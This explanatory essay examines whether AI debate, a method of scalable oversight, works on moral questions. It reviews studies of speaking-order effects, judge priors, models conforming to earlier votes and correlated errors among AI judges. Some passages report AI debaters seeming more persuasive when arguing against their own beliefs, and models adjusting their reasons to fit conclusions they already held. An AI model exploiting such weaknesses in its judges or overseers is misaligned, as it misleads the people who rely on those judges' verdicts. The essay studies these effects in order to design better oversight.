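The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to directly testing argument order in AI debate on moral questions. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The only judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater argued against every other on all 145 scenarios, with three turns per side and about 200 words per turn. In sequential debates, the second debater could read and answer the first debater's latest argument and had the last word. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument.

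Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two per scenario, with each model speaking first in one of them. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more. Carro and colleagues chart the counts but give no overall percentage. Statistical significance requires about 163 wins, or 56%, so the second speaker must have won at least about that many in each of those five pairings.

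The second speaker's advantage could also come from how the sides were chosen. The opening debater chose first, and the models tended to choose the side that a fictional judge with opposing views would like, so the second speaker often defended the position the opener had originally believed. The real judge had no persona, only an instruction to be objective. If it shared the debaters' original beliefs, the second speaker would win more often because it had the side the judge already preferred. Having the models take turns opening doesn't remove this problem, because if both would choose the same side, the opener defends that side in both debates.

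The judge's consistency makes this explanation more plausible. In sequential debates, an average of 86% of its verdicts on a given scenario favored the same side. The average was 85% in simultaneous debates, where the researchers had each model argue both sides and swapped the order in which the judge read the arguments, so changing the debaters and the reading order together affected only a minority of verdicts there. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

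Those beliefs may also help explain why the debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. In simultaneous debates, the models' persuasiveness ratings on a chess-style scale ranged from +111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini, and all four scored higher when arguing for their own view. But many of the scenarios were easy. In one, a judge must decide whether to take a bribe to let a defendant go, and in another, a student must decide whether to look up answers during an online exam. A model defending the bribe is arguing against its own belief, but it also has the weaker case, and the debate's judge probably disagrees with it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sincerity from that of having the more acceptable side.

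People's roles can also shape what they sincerely believe. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on the American legal system, suggests that playing an adversarial role shifts legal actors' own view of a case towards their side. This can't explain the AI models' result, because the researchers measured the models' beliefs before the debates.

GPT-5-chat, which graded individual arguments without knowing who had written them, rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could resemble lying in people, which takes more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI systems. Alternatively, an awkward position may simply require more examples and explanation. A debater's chances on a moral question may depend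 on whether the judge has to choose a side or grade the arguments, although the two tasks also used different AI judges.

### Models that answer one after another

Order can also affect debaters directly. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had AI models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The dilemmas came from the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They argued without a separate judge until they agreed or had completed four rounds. They were told to look for the correct verdict and not to change their answer just to reach consensus.

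In one format, two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons. The table shows the share of all 1,000 dilemmas on which their first verdicts agreed, and the share on which each model later changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Revised first verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
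| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The gap in revision rates is wider when only initial disagreements are counted, since models had reason to revise only if they disagreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 46.4% of the dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in about 89% of those and GPT-4.1 in about 1%. GPT-4.1 also judged the writer not at fault far more often than Gemini did. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, the writer was usually favored when the two models reached agreement.

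In the other format the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 no longer looked stubborn. When Claude went first, its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in immediate agreement nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, the figure was only about 40%. To separate the causes, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which the score of each possible verdict is, in simplified form,

baseline + α × (1 if it was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ × (number of models that have already chosen it in this round).

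The baseline covers the model's general preferences and the dilemma itself. A model with a high α tends to stick to its own verdict, and one with a high γ tends to follow whoever has just answered. (The full version also counts verdicts from earlier rounds.) For GPT-4.1, γ was 2.22, so one earlier vote for a verdict multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it over any particular alternative by e^2.22, or about 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have been split evenly between two verdicts, another model's vote for one of them would raise its chance of choosing that verdict from 50% to about 90%. That chance would be 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, tended to move away from the earlier answer, and its chance would fall to about 33%.

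GPT-4.1 also had the highest α of the three main models. It rarely abandoned a verdict it had given, but often adopted another model's verdict if it had not yet given one. An experimenter who used only one format would have called it either rigid or compliant. When three models took turns, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict still depended on the order in which they answered. When GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude last, more than 70% of the final verdicts were that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude answered second.

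These results come from models that answered without extended reasoning and that newer ones have since replaced. Each debate ran only once, so the outcome for any one dilemma could change on another run. The results show how debaters influence each other, not how a debate influences an independent judge. But if a panel of AI judges voted in turn, the same problem could arise, and a unanimous verdict might mostly reflect the first vote. Having all the judges answer before they see each other's votes would prevent this in the first round, though with models like GPT-4.1 it would also make their first answers hard to change.

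### Why factual debates can live with order effects

Order affects factual verdicts too. The mock jurors were deciding whether someone was guilty, and the teams that ran the story experiments took precautions against order effects. According to Carro and colleagues, factual debate studies have mostly had both sides write at the same time and then swapped the order of their arguments. None of the experiments described here measured order effects on factual and moral questions with the same judges, so it is unclear whether moral verdicts are more sensitive to order. But researchers have different options for dealing with order effects on the two kinds of question.

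Suppose a judge picks the right answer to factual questions 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks last, and 60% when the honest debater speaks first. If a is the judge's accuracy without any order effect and b is the advantage of speaking last, then averaging over both orders gives

½[(a + b) + (a − b)] = a,

or 70% in this example. The advantage cancels out if it is equally large for both sides, and the researchers learn how good the judge is. That is all they need for comparing debate with consultancy.

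The same arithmetic works on moral questions for some purposes. If the judge favors keeping a promise in 80% of dilemmas when that side speaks last and in 60% when it speaks first, the average is again 70%. The average measures how strongly the judge leans towards keeping promises, apart from the effect of speaking order. Swapping the order also makes it fair to compare two debaters' win rates, and Carro and colleagues used it for this purpose in their simultaneous debates.

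But on at least 20% of such dilemmas, the order alone decides the verdict. Someone who asks whether to keep a particular promise gets one answer in one order and the opposite answer in the other, so averaging the two gives a tie. A factual question can also end in a tie, but then researchers can look up the answer. They can also test both orders on many questions with known answers, then use the more accurate order, perhaps the one where the critic speaks last, on questions whose answers they don't know. For moral questions, researchers can't use a score to show that one order is better.

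Averaging the ratings still requires a choice about how to weigh the two orders. For the trolley cases, the two ratings of Switch average 3.7, which makes diverting the boxcar slightly good, but this assumes that both orders deserve equal weight. Someone could instead keep the 4.2 on the grounds that reading Push first helps people notice what is wrong with using the switch, or keep the 3.2 on the grounds that the horror of pushing a person distorts their view of a different act. These are moral reasons for preferring one order, and the judge would have to evaluate them in some order too.

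## How success could be measured without an answer key

Researchers who can't score a moral verdict can check whether it is stable. They can see whether it stays the same when the speakers swap places, whether it settles as the debate goes on, and whether other judges reach it independently. They can also ask the judge again weeks later, or change a detail that all sides call irrelevant. These checks can expose a bad way of deciding, but they can't show that a verdict is right.

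### Swapping the speakers

Suppose a judge hears debates on 100 dilemmas twice, once with each side speaking last.

| Result | Dilemmas | Debates won by the second speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| Second speaker wins both times | 30 | 60 |
| First speaker wins both times | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 120 of 200 |

When the verdict stays the same, the winning side speaks last in one debate and first in the other, so the second speaker wins once. Overall, the second speaker wins 60% of the debates, which looks like a modest advantage. Yet 40% of the dilemmas have no stable verdict. If s is the share of dilemmas in which the second speaker wins both times, and f the share in which the first speaker does, then

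second speaker's win rate = ½ + (s − f)/2,

share of dilemmas without a stable verdict = s + f.

Effects in opposite directions cancel in the win rate but not in the share of unstable dilemmas. If s and f were both 20%, the second speaker would win half of the debates, and 40% of the dilemmas would still have no stable verdict. Researchers therefore need to compare the two verdicts on each dilemma.

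Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same. A judge who tossed a coin would change verdict on half of the dilemmas, so researchers should also repeat some debates in the same order. If 15 verdicts in 100 changed without a swap, only changes beyond those 15 would be evidence of an order effect. A more accurate judge helps but doesn't remove the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of AI judges that compare pairs of answers, found that one of the stronger models still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

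Irving and colleagues suggest a remedy used in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to offset the first player's advantage. A debate judge who gave scores could apply a similar handicap. This works if speaking last gives the same advantage in every debate. In the example, the first speaker had the advantage in 10 dilemmas, and a handicap against the second speaker would increase it.

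### Waiting for the verdict to settle

The 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues includes another check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate, they write, the method isn't working.

Suppose one judge's confidence in Alice's answer goes from 50% to 70%, then 35%, 68% and 33%. This judge is following whoever spoke last, and stopping the debate one statement earlier would have reversed the verdict. Another judge's confidence goes from 50% to 70%, then 58%, 63% and 61%, which suggests that more argument would change it little.

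A settled verdict may still be a bad one. It may have settled only because the debaters ran out of new points or the judge got tired. A judge who begins at 95% and stays there also passes this check. A verdict can depend on how the debate begins, too. Dana, the invented council member, would settle on a verdict about the injection room whether she heard the bereaved sister or the neighbor first, so she would pass this check. But the two verdicts would be opposite, so she would fail the order test.

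### Asking other judges

If several judges decide separately and agree, the verdict probably doesn't come from one judge's mood or lapse of attention. Disagreement is harder to interpret. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines thousands of decisions by 21 court judges. For 17 of them, a few simple rules about matters such as the defendant's age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of their decisions, but the rules differed between judges. Two judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Both may be very consistent, but their consistency doesn't show which one treats young people correctly.

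According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, current oversight methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask, but experts are likely to disagree about some of them. On a value question, their disagreement might mean that someone is mistaken or that the question has no single answer.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the judges share the same faults. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates how closely errors go together when several copies of one AI model vote. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, n judges provide roughly as much information as

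n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For panels of one model, Qwen3, the estimates of ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 on one set of questions. With ρ = 0.95, seven judges are worth 7/6.7, or about 1.04. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent either.

The researchers could calculate this correlation because they knew which answers were right. On a moral dilemma, they would see only that the votes agree, which could come from shared good judgment or shared prejudice.

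### Asking again weeks later

Asking judges again later can screen out verdicts that depended on the pressure of the moment. According to research that Teng and colleagues cite, when people adjust their views to match others', the effect typically fades within about three days. A judge who only wanted to agree with a confident debater might therefore give a different answer two weeks later.

But persuasion can last too. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, shifts towards strictness and towards leniency both lasted two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports lasting shifts in people's moral inclinations after they discussed dilemmas with AI models instructed to take a particular moral approach. If a follow-up can confirm opposite verdicts depending on which advocate a person happened to meet, passing it is weak evidence that either verdict is better.

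In a tougher follow-up, the judge would hear the best case for the other side before answering again. This could expose a verdict that lasted only because nobody had challenged it, but it would not expose one that the judge, for bad reasons, defends against every challenge.

### Judges who pass for the wrong reasons

The remaining check is to change a detail that all sides call irrelevant, such as the name on a résumé in the proposed experiment, and see whether the judgment changes. This can reveal a prejudice, but only one that people already recognize as a prejudice.

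The table shows how three bad judges would do on the five checks. One decides at random, one sides with whoever spoke last, and one has a fixed prejudice.

| Check | Decides at random | Follows the last speaker | Has a fixed prejudice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict in either order | Fails on about half of the dilemmas | Fails | Passes |
| Verdict settles during the debate | Fails | Fails | Passes |
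| Independent judges agree | Fails | Passes if they all hear the same order | Passes if they share the prejudice |
| Judge endorses the verdict weeks later | Fails about half of the time | May pass | Passes |
| Irrelevant details make no difference | Passes on average | Passes on average | Fails only if all sides call the detail irrelevant |

Requiring all five checks would exclude a judge who decides at random or one who follows the last speaker, but not one who thinks that people who take illegal drugs deserve no help. This judge would vote against the injection room whichever side spoke first, never waver, and say the same a month later. Like-minded colleagues would agree. The last check wouldn't exclude this judge either, because opponents of the room consider it highly relevant that the people it would save are breaking the law.

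AI judges can look very much like this. The judge Carro and colleagues used was also consistent outside debates. When it received arguments from only one adviser per session, and the side argued varied between sessions, an average of 78% of its verdicts on a scenario still favored the same side.

Factual questions show how misleading such stability can be. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave some AI judges a false belief about each topic. In panels of three copies of the same model, these judges were right on 10.9% of questions before reading a debate and 3.9% afterwards. Since each question had two possible answers, any two judges who were each right 3.9% of the time would agree on at least 92% of questions. The debate made the judges' answers more uniform and more often wrong, but without an answer key, researchers would see only the uniformity.

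### Comparing reasons with conclusions

Political scientists have developed a measure that doesn't reward agreement. The Deliberative Reason Index shows whether people who share reasons also share preferences. Before and after a discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the topic, such as "A city should prevent deaths even among people who break the law", and rank a few policies.

For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the statements are and how similar their policy rankings are. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for exactly opposite orders. The index is

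DRI = 1 − (2/n_p) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|,

where C stands for a person's ratings of the considerations, P for their ranking of the policies, and n_p for the number of pairs. In other words, it is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

Three council members form three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity of reasons | Similarity of preferences | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
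| A and C | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| B and C | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. Members A and C disagree more about the reasons than about the policies. If a discussion made them see that their policy preferences should differ as much as their reasons do, the similarity of their preferences would fall to −0.5 and their gap to zero. The index would then rise to 0.8, although they would agree less about what to do.

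This makes the index better suited to value questions than a count of how many people agree. It still can't detect a shared prejudice. If every member rated the statements identically out of contempt for drug users, and also ranked the policies identically, the index would be 1. It also doesn't show whether the reasons led to the preferences. Someone who picks a policy and then finds reasons for it can raise the index as much as someone who follows the reasons to a policy.

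In August 2026, Flechtner used the index to study AI models in 1,980 runs, with groups of five models on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In 660 of these runs, the models answered the survey twice without a discussion, as a baseline. When the models received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the index by about 0.029 on average, compared with about 0.099 in the human assemblies. When the instructions only told them to deliberate, the gain was smaller and not reliably different from zero.

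The gain was weakest on value-laden topics. It was largest, at about 0.24, for a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative for health care reform in Switzerland and begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, these differences are suggestive at best. The models' discussions still scored well on an automated measure of qualities such as respect and justification, averaging 2.94 out of 4, close to the 2.98 of a human deliberation. An experimenter who rated only discussion quality would have missed the difference measured by the index.

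In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models contrasting viewpoints based on those of real participants. The models then moved closer together in their ratings of the considerations but not in their policy preferences. People in the assemblies moved closer together on both, especially on preferences. This suggests that the models were adjusting their reasons to fit conclusions they already had, though the trial covered only three topics.

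These results come from group deliberation, not judged debate, so the small gains don't show that debate would fail to help a human judge. Researchers could adapt the index by having several people watch the same debate and complete the survey before and after it. That would show whether the debate helped people connect their preferences to their reasons, but not whether those reasons were good.

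### Counting endorsements

Another approach is to ask the people affected whether they accept the result. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes their opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system produces revised versions for them to rank.

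Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for winning, but they were not professionals. Tessler and colleagues also measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points after deliberation, but did not change in separate groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

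The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, and agreement rose again. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on the people who sign up for online studies, but the same team ran both tests.

Higher agreement does not mean better judgment. A group split four to one over a policy gains 40 points whether it ends in unanimous support or unanimous opposition. The system also doesn't check facts, so a statement that everyone accepts may contain a shared mistake.

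People may also endorse a statement without changing their minds. In one set of groups, participants said in 67% of rounds that the group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text, but in 60% of rounds they reported no change of view. The statement may have put their position more clearly, or been vague enough to suit several positions. Flechtner argues that the published results can't show whether participants had worked through their differences or whether the AI had found wording that everyone could accept. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may itself conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it.

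Someone also has to decide how to combine the endorsements. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. One statement gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and the other gets 4 from everyone. The first statement has the higher average, 5 to 4. If the aim is to satisfy the person who objects most, the second wins because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that an earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule, and that designers could adjust the rule to give minorities more influence. Choosing between such rules is also a value judgment, so a success score based on endorsement already includes an answer to a moral question.

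### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested transfer directly. Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral questions but used an AI judge, and they recommend human judges for future work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers human judges, but only on factual questions.

In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges, all from university debate teams, rated debates about values without knowing whether people or AI models had produced them. They gave AI debates high marks for expressing values clearly, but when they compared a human debate with an AI one, they chose the human debate 74% of the time as the one that kept better to its central values. The judges assessed how well each debate presented its values, not which side was right.

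A direct test would give the same human judges and the same debaters matched factual and value questions. One pair could be about the injection room. For the factual question, judges decide whether burglaries increased near such a room in another city. For the value question, they receive the agreed numbers of deaths and units of disturbance, and decide whether the council should open the room. The questions should match in difficulty, in how strongly judges feel about them beforehand, and in how much the debaters know that the judges don't. Otherwise, one of these factors could explain a difference in results, rather than the difference between facts and values.

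Judges would give a verdict and a confidence level before the debate, after each round, and several weeks later. The researchers would randomize the speaking order and vary the advocates' skill, so that some debates were evenly matched and others gave one side the better advocate. For comparison, other judges would hear a single consultant, or two advocates who do not reply to each other.

The order test is harder to run with people than with AI models, because a person who has judged a debate in one order will remember it when judging the other. Researchers could use a separate group of judges for each order, but this would show only the net effect. In the example with 100 dilemmas, they would find that a side won 20 percentage points more often when it spoke last, but not that 40% of the dilemmas had no stable verdict. The groups would also have to be large. If the sides are evenly matched,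 the margin of error on the difference in a side's win rate between the two orders is about 14 percentage points with 100 judgments per order, and about seven with 400.

The factual half of the experiment could show which signs of success are reliable. In the October 2026 study, human judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 75.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which they did in only 27.6% of judgments. Researchers could also check whether factual verdicts that stay the same when the order changes, or after a month's delay, are more often right. If so, the same signs would be stronger evidence of success on value questions, though someone who doubts that debate's gains transfer to those questions could equally doubt that these signs do.

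### What the results would mean

Two results together would be evidence that the gains from debate carry over to value questions. The first is that debate, compared with consultancy, reduces the influence of speaking order and advocate skill by about as much on value questions as on factual ones. The second is that judges who began on opposite sides move closer together and still accept their reasons for doing so weeks later, after hearing new objections.

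If the gains instead depend on checkable facts, debate should make judges more accurate on the factual questions, but on the value questions the last speaker or the better advocate should win about as often as without direct replies. Questions that mix facts and values would provide the clearest evidence. If a debate about the injection room improved verdicts while the number of deaths was in dispute, but not once judges had the agreed figures, resolving the factual dispute would explain the gain.

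If the considered verdict is itself the standard, judges don't have to agree with each other, but each judge's own verdict should stay the same when they reach it by different routes, and they should stand by it. The most damaging result would be many judges like Dana, whose verdicts depend on whom they hear first and who would defend either verdict afterwards. To look for such judges, the follow-up could show them the debate in the other order and tell them that this order had led other people to the opposite verdict. If judges then changed their minds, their earlier verdict had not been their considered one. If they kept it, they might have good reasons, or they might only be defending the conclusion they reached first.

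A shared prejudice could produce almost the same results as successful transfer. Judges from similar backgrounds might converge on a verdict, keep it whichever order the arguments came in, and endorse it a month later because they all overlooked the same thing. The researchers should therefore recruit judges who disagree strongly about the topic beforehand, including people the decision would affect.
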